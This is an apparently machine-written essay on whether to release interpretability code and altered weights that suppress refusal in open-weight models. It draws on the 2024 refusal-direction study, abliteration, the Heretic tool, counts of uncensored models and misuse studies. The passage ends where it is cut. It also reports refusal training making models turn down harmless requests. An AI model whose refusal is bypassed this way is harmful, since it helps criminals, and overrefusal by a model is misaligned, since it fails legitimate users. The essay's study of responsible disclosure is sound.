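# Releasing interpretability code that can disable AI safeguards: disclaimers, licences, access limits and reproducibility

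## What an interpretability release contains and why some of it can disable safeguards

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, often by changing the model's internal states and observing the effect. Researchers in the field usually publish code with their papers so that others can check the results. When a paper is about how a language model refuses harmful requests, the code used to check the results may also stop the model from refusing. A team that has written such code must decide how much of it to release, to whom, when and on what terms, and it mostly cannot reverse the decision.

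Researchers call this kind of work dual-use, meaning that it can be used to protect or to harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, applies the term to interpretability techniques in general. It recommends weighing the harm that a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour could do, and leaving the analysis unpublished if the harm is serious enough. It also opposes restricting interpretability research as such. The two positions are compatible, but neither settles what a team should do with a particular piece of code.

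### How researchers study the inside of a model

A language model is a large computation governed by numbers called weights, or parameters, which are learned during training. When a user sends text, the model combines it with the weights in a long series of steps, and the intermediate results are the model's internal states, or activations. Nobody writes a model's abilities into the weights by hand. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

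Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for those mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues describe one of its main approaches as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal, such as controlling that behaviour more precisely. This definition matters for release decisions because a researcher who can change a behaviour on purpose has shown some understanding of it, which makes the means of changing it part of the scientific result.

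The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists interpretability among the techniques that developers have so far used little in production systems. For now, the field's main output is papers with accompanying code.

### What trained refusal is

Safeguards are measures that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are outside the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. Trained refusal is inside the model. To add it, the developer takes a model that already writes fluently and trains it further until it declines certain requests. The two common methods, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people preferred.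 Both methods store the refusal in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

Refusal training can make models refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's question about poisons. This is one good reason to study it. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained small open models on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, then withstood more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusals of prompts that only looked harmful rose above 20%. The wording of the training examples may be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* separates the refusing sentence from the explanation that follows it and finds that the refusing sentence itself contributes significantly to false refusals.

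Researchers also want to know how robust refusal is. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods across three open models and found that the method changes how the model computes refusal internally. None of the methods combined refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and safety behaviour that a developer can correct with small, targeted edits. These goals are in some tension, because if a developer can correct refusal with a small edit, others may be able to edit it too.

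### Why a test of refusal can suppress refusal

To find a pattern of internal states that appears whenever a model processes a certain concept, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from those states. A successful probe shows only a correlation, because the information may be present in the model without affecting its answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then confirm by other means.

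The standard way to confirm a hypothesis about a model's internal states is to change those states and observe the effect on its output. In a harmless textbook case, a researcher runs a model on a sentence about the capital of France, substitutes internal states from a run about the capital of Italy, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the substituted states carry information that the model uses. If it doesn't, the hypothesis is doubtful, even if the correlation behind it was strong.

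Readers are right to ask for evidence from interventions, and interpretability researchers have learned to insist on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. It cites convincing interpretations that later proved false and cases where different methods gave different explanations of the same phenomenon.

The same reasoning applies to refusal as to the capital city. If some internal state is necessary for refusal, the model will stop refusing when that state is absent. A direct test of this claim therefore produces a model that has stopped refusing, if the claim is true. Making a model refuse harmless requests can't replace this test, because it tests a different claim, that the state is enough to cause refusal. Designing the experiment more tactfully therefore doesn't remove the problem. The code that would persuade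 a sceptic is a safety-bypass technique, meaning any method that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should block.

How much this matters depends on how hard refusal is to remove. Existing work suggests that refusal training makes shallow changes that others can undo with little effort. In support, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites studies of both further training and interventions, including a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues. Developers and regulators who rely on refusal need to know about this finding. According to the same review, knowledge of a model's internals should also help developers attack their own systems before outsiders do.

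Interpretability code is not generally hazardous. Much of it concerns arithmetic, grammar, factual recall or the quality of the field's own tools, and only some of it intervenes on a model. The hazard arises when an intervention targets a safeguard in a model that outsiders can alter.

### Why open weights put a model beyond its developer's reach

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places such models towards one end of a range of access. At the other end, nobody outside the company has access to the model. In between, users can reach it through an application, send it requests from their own programs, or pay to fine-tune it on the developer's machines. Users of an ordinary hosted model see only the text that goes in and comes out. They can't run intervention code on it, because its internal states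 stay on the company's servers. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computer can inspect and change every internal state.

A developer can ship external safeguards such as filters with an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. That leaves trained refusal as the main safeguard, and enough further training on enough data will undo that too. In their view, training methods meant to resist this can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

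The developer also cannot withdraw open weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside evaluators found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that updates to open-weight models help only where people choose to install them. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users can also copy, modify, host and share the weights without the developer knowing.

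Platforms that host models can take copies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users but a poor one against motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere or may have kept their own. It similarly says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the highly motivated few. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already in circulation with deliberately disabled safeguards. A convenient tool could matter if most people cannot remove refusal themselves, but it may add very little if they can already download a model without refusal. A team would need to estimate the added risk, which is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow.

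None of this makes releasing open weights a mistake, because interpretability research outside the large companies depends on them. Without the weights, a researcher cannot intervene on a model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

### What comes with a paper

An artifact is anything that a team releases with a paper. The artifacts for *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) are evaluation code, result files and a set of trained sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that split a model's internal states into more readable pieces. The paper's checklist marks the question about safeguards for high-risk releases "not applicable", on the ground that these are analysis tools for small and medium-sized models with no demonstrated dual-use risk, which seems right.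 Nguyen and colleagues also released code and models, but their subject is refusal itself.

The table below orders the common artifacts by how much work each leaves for someone who wants a model that does not refuse, from most to least.

| Artifact | What it is | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | The paper's account of the finding and the method | Expertise, and the time to write and debug code |
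| Analysis code | Code that reads internal states and produces statistics or plots, leaving the model unchanged | Any code that intervenes |
| Intervention code | Code that changes internal states and records the effect | A model, suitable data, computing power and some skill |
| Harmful-prompt set | Requests that a model ought to refuse, for measuring how often it does | A way of getting answers to them |
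| Computed data for named models | Numbers that the team has already worked out from particular models | The matching model and the code that uses the numbers |
| Altered weights | A complete copy of a model with the change built in | Hardware and ordinary software for running models |
| Hosted service | An altered model running on someone's server | A browser or an account |

The order is rough, and prompt sets fit it badly because a list of harmful requests doesn't change a model. They are in the middle because they help check whether a bypass works, and they may be hazardous themselves if the requests contain specialist detail. Artifacts can also be riskier together than separately. Intervention code may need a day of calculation for each new model, but if the release includes the results for five popular models, users can skip that step for those models. A team that reviews its files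 one at a time can miss this.

The public is already familiar with altered weights in the form of abliterated models, which are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they rarely refuse. "Uncensored" is a looser label for models that have lost their refusals by any method. To someone downloading them, a research group's altered weights would look like another of these models, regardless of why the group made them.

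At the bottom of the table, the release that is easiest to use still leaves the team some control. A hosted service takes the least effort to use, yet its operator can record requests, limit their number and shut it down. Altered weights take a little more effort and leave the team with no control at all. Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder body whose partners include large AI companies, cites rate limits as a reason to offer a hosted interface instead of the underlying code. Its list of separately releasable parts is shorter and more general (insights, data, model, code, interface), but it follows the same principle that a team can decide separately how far to release each part. The Partnership gives the example of code that trains a model on a single processor, which has much less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds.

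### Where the release norms came from

The oldest precedent for these decisions comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the developer privately and allows time for a response before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Security conferences now have ethics rules that cover such questions. According to Partnership on AI, the practice is hard to copy in machine learning because there is often nobody to tell. If a new method produces realistic fake video, for example, it exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no developer to notify.

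Researchers who find a weakness in how a named model refuses requests can report it privately to the model's developer, which is the first step of coordinated disclosure. The next step, fixing the flaw, is less effective for open-weight models than for ordinary software, because the developer can improve the next version but cannot repair the copies people already hold.

*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes a prevailing norm of openness in machine learning, which early leaders of the field deliberately created so that others could evaluate each advance and build on it. OpenAI departed from this norm on 14 February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), presented the model's results and listed concerns about misleading news, impersonation, abusive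 content and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

The models were then published gradually so that people could assess each one before the next appeared, an approach that became known as staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, four universities and research centres studied the larger versions under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. This was an early form of gated access,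 which limits a release to people who identify themselves, accept conditions or win approval.

The reaction was mixed. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and Crootof records the suggestion that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct, but thought the release strategy "could have been much better" and objected to unsupported hints of danger. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute held back the large version of a similar model called GROVER, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but then decided not to. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, in part to show that they could.

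Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, mostly with limited technical understanding, but little sign of anyone attempting it. This doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse, because the forums would look the same if the model were harmless or if the release had been managed well, and state-backed groups do not plan in public anyway. Two of the report's other observations apply better to interpretability code. The first is that secrecy was no longer workable, because the smaller model and the description were already public and motivated people could reproduce the rest. The second is that Solaiman and colleagues expected trouble from easy interfaces, which let unskilled people use a capability they would otherwise lack. This second observation supports ranking artifacts by how much work they leave to the user, as the table does.

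The release of GPT-2 is only partly comparable, because OpenAI was withholding a capability that few others had and could release a weaker version first. Code that suppresses refusals gives users access to abilities that public models already have, without adding new knowledge. There may be no weaker version of the code to release first, but a team can still publish its paper and release the code later or not at all.

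Meanwhile, the Partnership on AI worked on the general problem, with contributions from OpenAI, and produced a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Under the Partnership's guidance, a team that doesn't want to release everything at once can delay publication until mitigations are ready, release in stages, set a release date in advance, wait for an outside event such as a rival's publication, share with trusted groups, or attach conditions of use. These measures make misuse harder and gain time, but they may not prevent it permanently, and holding back key parts of the work prevents other researchers from reproducing it.

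The Partnership also collected examples of problems that well-meaning teams can face. In one, a team withholds its data because it believes this is the responsible choice, and loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public. In another, an organisation analyses the risks carefully and publishes only the parts it considers safe, but a student reconstructs the rest from them. Crootof adds that a company may cite security in bad faith when its real motive is commercial advantage. She recommends that researchers say openly what a system can do and why they are withholding something, so that others can judge whether the reason is credible.

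### An invented case

Suppose a university group has finished a paper on how five open-weight models from several developers refuse harmful requests. The group claims that certain internal states are necessary for refusal in all five. It tested this by intervening on those states, so the paper's main result also demonstrates that the refusals can fail.

Besides the paper, the project folder contains intervention code, computed data, harmful prompts and altered weights. The code works on the five models and would need some adaptation for others. The data, computed for each of the five, let a user skip the slowest part of the work. Some of the prompts come from earlier collections, and the group wrote others. The altered weights are full copies of the models with refusal suppressed, which a doctoral student saved to avoid repeating the same change before every experiment. The group has never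 run a public service and does not plan to.

To repeat the main experiment, a reader would need the code and the prompts. They could recompute the data at some expense, and they wouldn't need the altered weights. Nobody outside the group has seen any of this material yet. The student would like a public repository to open the day the paper goes online, in six weeks.

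## Estimating the risk a release adds

Before the group in the invented case decides what to put in its repository, it needs some idea of how much risk the release would add. People can already download models that don't refuse, so the added risk depends on how many more people could get one, how much sooner, and for which models. Nobody can measure this reliably in advance, but two frameworks from the time of the GPT-2 debate help to organise an estimate. The group can also look at one well-documented case, a 2024 study of refusal. Its researchers explained why they thought publication was safe, and the study's supervisor later changed his mind about part of the explanation.

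### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research will increase or reduce its misuse. Attackers may learn from the publication, but so may people building defences. The framework covers only this security effect, not other benefits of publishing such as scientific progress. A team can therefore use it to conclude that a release would help attackers more than defenders, and still have good reason to publish.

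Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They also gain little if they can't understand the work or lack something else they need to use it. The people who gain most have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this range depends on what the team releases. A new insight mainly helps very capable people who had nearly reached it themselves, while code mainly helps less capable people, because an expert could write it from the paper.

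Defenders may also have the knowledge already. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many of them will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and what it costs to get it to everyone affected. By these criteria, disclosing software flaws is useful to defenders, since a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper on locks in buildings, which showed that someone with one ordinary key could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths called the paper's author irresponsible.

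Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

That reason doesn't fit refusal code well, because the weakness is in the model rather than in people's habits. But as with the locks, the developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies already in use. The defensive benefit of publishing must therefore come mostly from later decisions, such as a developer adding other protections to its next model or a regulator ceasing to rely on refusal. Publishing Provides this benefit only if the developer or regulator would not have learned the same thing from earlier papers.

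### Why researchers disagree about openness

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, start from a conflict between two principles in the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI: researchers should restrict access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, but AI research should remain open to everyone. Some people value openness for its own sake, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements come from more specific beliefs about risks, whether restriction works, and future needs.

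Supporters of restriction worry mainly about malicious use, while supporters of openness worry that restriction would leave control of AI with a few wealthy groups and countries. They also disagree about whether withholding a technology achieves anything. If enough people want it, another group may well release it, but a delay can still help if defenders use the time to prepare. People who expect much more dangerous systems to arrive soon have a reason to develop careful habits now, even if present systems don't require them.

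The risk a release adds depends partly on future models, because people can keep using the code after newer models replace the ones it was tested on. In 2024 a team could reasonably say that open models gave criminals little help. By May 2026 open-weight models were less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. If a method from 2024 still works on the newer models, its users gain whatever capabilities those models have. An estimate based only on the models in the paper will therefore be too low if the method generalises, which is usually what the paper claims.

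### How the 2024 study justified its release

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple internal change could largely switch off refusal in 13 open chat models. The paper's first page links to the published code.

Arditi and colleagues had argued in an online preview earlier that year that publication introduced no new risk. They reasoned that other researchers had already shown that further training removes refusal cheaply, and that the developers of every model in the study had published versions without safety training. They admitted that their own method was simpler and even cheaper, but thought it worth sharing as further evidence that refusal is fragile, which might inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage work on stronger safeguards.

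In the conference version of the paper, the researchers are more cautious. They acknowledge that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for bypassing safeguards, but believe it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing open models. They put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used further training to remove most protections from a model of that size for under $200. The difference in cost would hardly deter someone planning a serious crime, but it might deter a hobbyist, as might the extra preparation that training requires.

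The change of wording from "no new risk" to "marginally lowers the bar" matters because it replaces a claim about what is possible with a claim about how many people will find it easy. The first claim was nearly true, since people could already remove refusal. Neither version of the paper contains any evidence about the second.

The argument also weakens the case that the release helps defenders. If everyone already knew that refusal was fragile, developers and regulators had less to learn from another demonstration. Arditi and colleagues could answer that a cheap, simple method is stronger evidence of fragility than an expensive one. This is true, but a cheap method is also more useful to someone who wants a model without refusals.

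### Objections to the preview, and the replies

The preview started a long online discussion, but little of it was about danger. One commenter objected to treating refusal as a safety matter, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is working properly and that refusals mostly enforce company policy. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, replied that the work was mainly a test of interpretability on a real task. He agreed that some corporate restrictions were silly, but thought refusal would matter for preventing misuse because later models would be able to help someone make biological weapons, which he didn't think the models of the time could do.

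Other commenters doubted that the method was useful and wanted to see it beat further training in a proper comparison. The authors conceded that they hadn't shown this and could only tentatively claim that their method was cheaper. One participant noted that people had welcomed the method as effective, which would be odd if they already had better tools.

Andy Zou, whose group had published related work in 2023, objected that his group had already demonstrated the main result. The authors replied that the earlier demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and that a similar approach had not worked consistently when they tried it. They added the missing citation.

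These arguments were about scientific credit and usefulness, but they also bear on safety. A new method that works more reliably than earlier ones is a better result but also more useful to people who want to misuse it, while a method that is no better adds little risk. A research team therefore has an incentive to stress what is new in its introduction and what is old in its ethics statement. A reader can check the safety argument by comparing the two.

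Nanda later reconsidered whether publishing had been a good idea. He had reasoned that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would train it further, and that with open models one such person could share the result with everyone else. He now thinks he underestimated how many people wanted an easier and cheaper method. Others wrote software libraries and tutorials for it. He still believes that altered models would have been available anyway, and that the study's largest effect was on research.

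### Testing the argument with numbers

To conclude that a release adds no risk, a team needs to know that the people who would misuse it can already do what it enables. People can already remove safeguards cheaply, but that alone doesn't show that these would-be misusers can.

Suppose that 1,000 people would do something harmful with a model that never refused. Before the release, 100 of them can bypass the safeguards. Afterwards 250 can, so the release has added 150 people and multiplied the number by two and a half. Now suppose instead that 240 could already bypass the safeguards and the number again rises to 250. The release has added 10 people, an increase of about 4%. The code and the final number are the same in both cases. The team could also truthfully write in either case that an easy method already existed, so that statement doesn't show whether the release added 150 people or 10.

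Numbers of people are not yet amounts of harm. A rough formula is:

added harm = (people able after − people able before) × share who go on to cause harm × average harm each causes

If 2% of the newly able people caused serious harm that they could not otherwise have caused, the release would add three such people in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Each of these quantities is uncertain. The newly able people may be less skilled or less determined than those who managed without the release, which would lower the share who cause harm. The average harm rises as open models become more capable.

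Nanda's point that one person can supply everybody else is the strongest defence of publication. If somebody has already put an altered copy of a suitable model online, nearly all 1,000 people may be able to download it, and code for making another copy adds almost no risk. The defence is weaker for new models because somebody still has to alter each one, and an easier method affects how many models people alter, how soon, and how well the altered copies work.

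Small additions can also accumulate. If 100 people can bypass safeguards and ten research teams each release something that enables another 15, the total rises to 250.

| Release | Able before | Able after | Increase as that team would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 115 | 15% |
| Fifth | 160 | 175 | 9% |
| Tenth | 235 | 250 | 6% |

Together the ten teams add 150 people, as many as the single release in the first case. Each team could call its own contribution marginal, and later teams would have a better case for saying so, because earlier releases have raised the baseline.

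Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard both the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing and the argument that a paper adds only a little to existing work. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This approach accounts for how small additions to risk accumulate, but a team that applied it literally would have to ignore that earlier releases are already public and that withholding a small variation on them may hinder research without protecting anyone.

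A more workable approach is to estimate the effect from the real baseline, then ask whether the result would still be acceptable if every similar team reasoned the same way. The answer depends on how much the releases overlap. If all ten help the same 150 people, only the first adds harm. The harm accumulates when each release helps someone new, for instance by covering another model or removing a difficult step. A team can usually tell whether its own code does this or only duplicates earlier releases.

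### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Researchers at NCITE, a counter-terrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods.

Another common figure, 8,600 uncensored models, comes from Sokhansanj, who searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise missing safeguards. The search ended on 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories. A repository is a folder that usually holds one model, but several repositories may hold the same model in different formats. Sokhansanj also kept ambiguous cases, and the search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", any of which might describe a model that still refuses harmful requests. So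 8,608 is a reasonable measure of how much such material was on the platform, but not of how many times someone had removed a model's safeguards.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original altered models separately from copies. The company's researchers collected 17,727 candidate repositories and used GPT-5 to sort them, which left 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and 725 were merged models and datasets. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. No person checked the sorting, and the researchers didn't measure its accuracy.

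*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines uncensored models more broadly, as any language models without proper safeguards. This includes models that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads. Model descriptions are often incomplete, so Lin and colleagues traced the models and datasets each model came from to infer whether it was likely to refuse. They then tested a random sample of 84 models, and all were uncensored.

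| Count | Source | What it includes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600, then over 6,000 | WXXI News | Models listed as abliterated | 2024, then May 2026 |
| 8,608 | Sokhansanj | Repositories that match keywords, including copies | To September 2025 |
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues | Models without proper safeguards, whether or not they ever had them | Published August 2025 |
| 12,360 | 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 |
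| 3,471 | 10a Labs | Originals only | January 2024 to March 2026 |

The rise from 8,608 to 12,360 is not a reliable trend, because it partly reflects a change of method. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, but the number of users can't be worked out from that total, because one person may download a model many times and Hugging Face does not publish user numbers.

The number of original altered models is the best guide to how often people alter models, and the number of copies shows how easily others can find the altered models. Both figures suggest that the baseline for estimating added risk is high for popular models.

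### Heretic

According to 10a Labs, altering a model required a working knowledge of its internals until late 2025. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates the process. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the original altered models published that month. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

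This is the best available evidence that an easier tool increases the supply of altered models even when other methods are already cheap. It also suggests that the increase includes a wider range of models, since one account used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days. That range weakens the argument that one determined person would have supplied everyone without the tool, because that person would have had much more work to do.

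Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole rise, however. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced about 155 models a month, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since a fifth of all originals carry no information about how they were made.

Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently, the same worry about concentration of power that Whittlestone and Ovadya describe. WXXI News reports that he is working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face remove abliterated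 models.

The worry about power is serious, and models that don't refuse have legitimate uses, including security research and law enforcement simulations of attacks. The comparison with a search engine is less convincing, because a search engine doesn't encourage its user. Samuel Hunter of NCITE is more concerned about how an altered model can do this over the course of a conversation, for instance by cheerfully approving a plan to make a bomb.

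Heretic also illustrates Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendation that researchers judge a line of research, not just a single paper. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said its text was too hard to control for a disinformation campaign, but later work soon began to make such text easier to control. Similarly, abliteration began as a variant of the method in the 2024 refusal study, then other people wrote tutorials and libraries, and eventually a tool for people with no expertise. Arditi and colleagues estimated the effect of their own method, as most researchers do in ethics statements. A better estimate would have included the tools that others were likely to build on it. They could hardly have predicted Heretic itself, but they could have expected somebody to automate a simple and popular procedure.

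### Evidence of misuse

Altered models answer harmful requests more often. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them and five unaltered models with 50 unsafe prompts. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times larger, which need more expensive computers.

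Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, published a related pilot test in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were altered versions that anyone could download. The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in the pilot. The testers sent each request once, as text, without a follow-up or any attempt to get round a refusal. They varied the stated purpose between harmful, neutral and benign.

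The models refused outright in 57% of cases and gave a warning before answering in another 15%. They complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% of the same requests when it was research. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

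To account for what people can already find online, the testers also ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and graded how much the responses added. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

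The comparison with web search is useful because it provides a baseline for measuring the model's contribution. But the results don't directly measure the risk that interpretability code adds. Models with their safeguards intact already helped in many cases, so removing refusal changes less than it would if they refused everything. Two altered models are also too few for a reliable estimate of the difference. The testers graded only text, so the results don't show whether anyone could have used it to carry out an attack.

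Lin and colleagues studied what people build with altered models. They found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models, mostly for unrestricted chat and sexual role-play, and less often for hacking and malicious code. Some of the sexual content involved children. In three underground forums, they found 32 listings about such models and experienced members teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal services. Those newcomers are close to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, since they can follow instructions and run scripts but would not have worked out the method alone.

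10a Labs later found 1,643 GitHub applications that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots, at 37%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a popular program and registry for running models on one's own computer. If that is right, application developers benefited more from convenient distribution of models than from easier ways to alter them.

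There is less evidence about actual crimes. WXXI News mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a cybercrime forum member who recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, with over 70 deaths, but its count is not limited to altered models. People run altered models on their own computers, where no company can see the requests, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. None of these sources establishes how many crimes would not have happened without an altered model.

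### Why growth after publication doesn't show that the paper caused it

The 2024 study may not be responsible for all of the tenfold rise in abliterated models that followed it, because Hugging Face as a whole was also growing very fast. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) counts 74,970 model repositories in October 2022 and 145,306 in March 2023. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) gives 555,755 for March 2024, and Sokhansanj puts the total above 2 million in September 2025, nearly a fourfold rise in 18 months. Abliterated models probably grew faster than this, though the periods don't match exactly, so platform growth probably accounts for only part of the tenfold rise.

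Counting models labelled "abliterated" also exaggerates the change, because the word didn't exist until shortly after the study's preview appeared, so the count had to start near zero. Some people who now abliterate a model would have removed its refusals anyway, by further training, and called the result "uncensored". A fairer test would track the number of all original altered models, made by any method, from well before the study until well after it.

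Sokhansanj's data come closest to this. Growth in uncensored models was strongest in the second half of 2024, soon after the study appeared, as one would expect if the study had an effect. But the jumps also coincided with the release of popular new base models, and growth later slowed when fewer notable ones appeared. The data can't separate these explanations because every model on the platform was exposed to the study at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

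The study very probably changed how people alter models, and it may well have increased how many models they alter. Abliteration descends from the study's method, the method became more common than the alternatives, and the study's supervisor accepts that there was real demand for it. It is much harder to say whether the study increased the number of people who could obtain a model without refusals, because many could already download one.

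Even if the study clearly had an effect, that would not settle whether the code should have been withheld. The paper describes the method, and a competent programmer could have reproduced it without the code. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that publishing without code often leads to further work that makes the method easier to use. Withholding the code might have delayed the tutorials and tools by weeks or months, or hardly at all. Nobody has data on this because the code and the paper were public at the same time.

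### An estimate for the invented group

The university group can't fill in the formula with real numbers, but it can find out which parts of its release would add risk. It can search Hugging Face for altered copies of its five models, note how soon they appeared after each model's release, and check whether public tools already work on all five. It can also check whether its own code does anything better than those tools. Code that damages the model less, or works on more models, adds some risk even where altered copies already exist.

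Suppose the group finds several altered copies of four of the models. The fifth came out a month ago, nobody has published an altered copy of it, and existing tools work badly on it. For the four older models, the group's altered weights would be added to many similar ones already available, and its code would mainly help people who want to repeat the experiment. Nearly all the added risk comes from the fifth model, for which the group would be releasing the first working code, the first computed data and the first altered copy. People with little skill could use that copy immediately.

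The group also has to consider models that don't exist yet. If its code works on the fifth model because it handles a new design that other developers are adopting, it may work on next year's models too, and the baseline for those is zero. If it works only because of a quirk of the fifth model, the added risk is limited to that model and will shrink as others publish altered copies of it. The group can check which explanation holds by testing the code on another recent model before the paper appears. It should also repeat its search shortly before publication, because six weeks is long enough for someone else to alter the fifth model.

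## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Other researchers can't check files that a team withholds, and this hinders them much more for some files than for others. The altered weights add the most risk of anything in the invented group's folder, but readers hardly need them to verify the paper. The intervention code is a harder decision because the main claim depends on it, and anyone who wanted to misuse the work would need it too.

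### What each artifact lets others check

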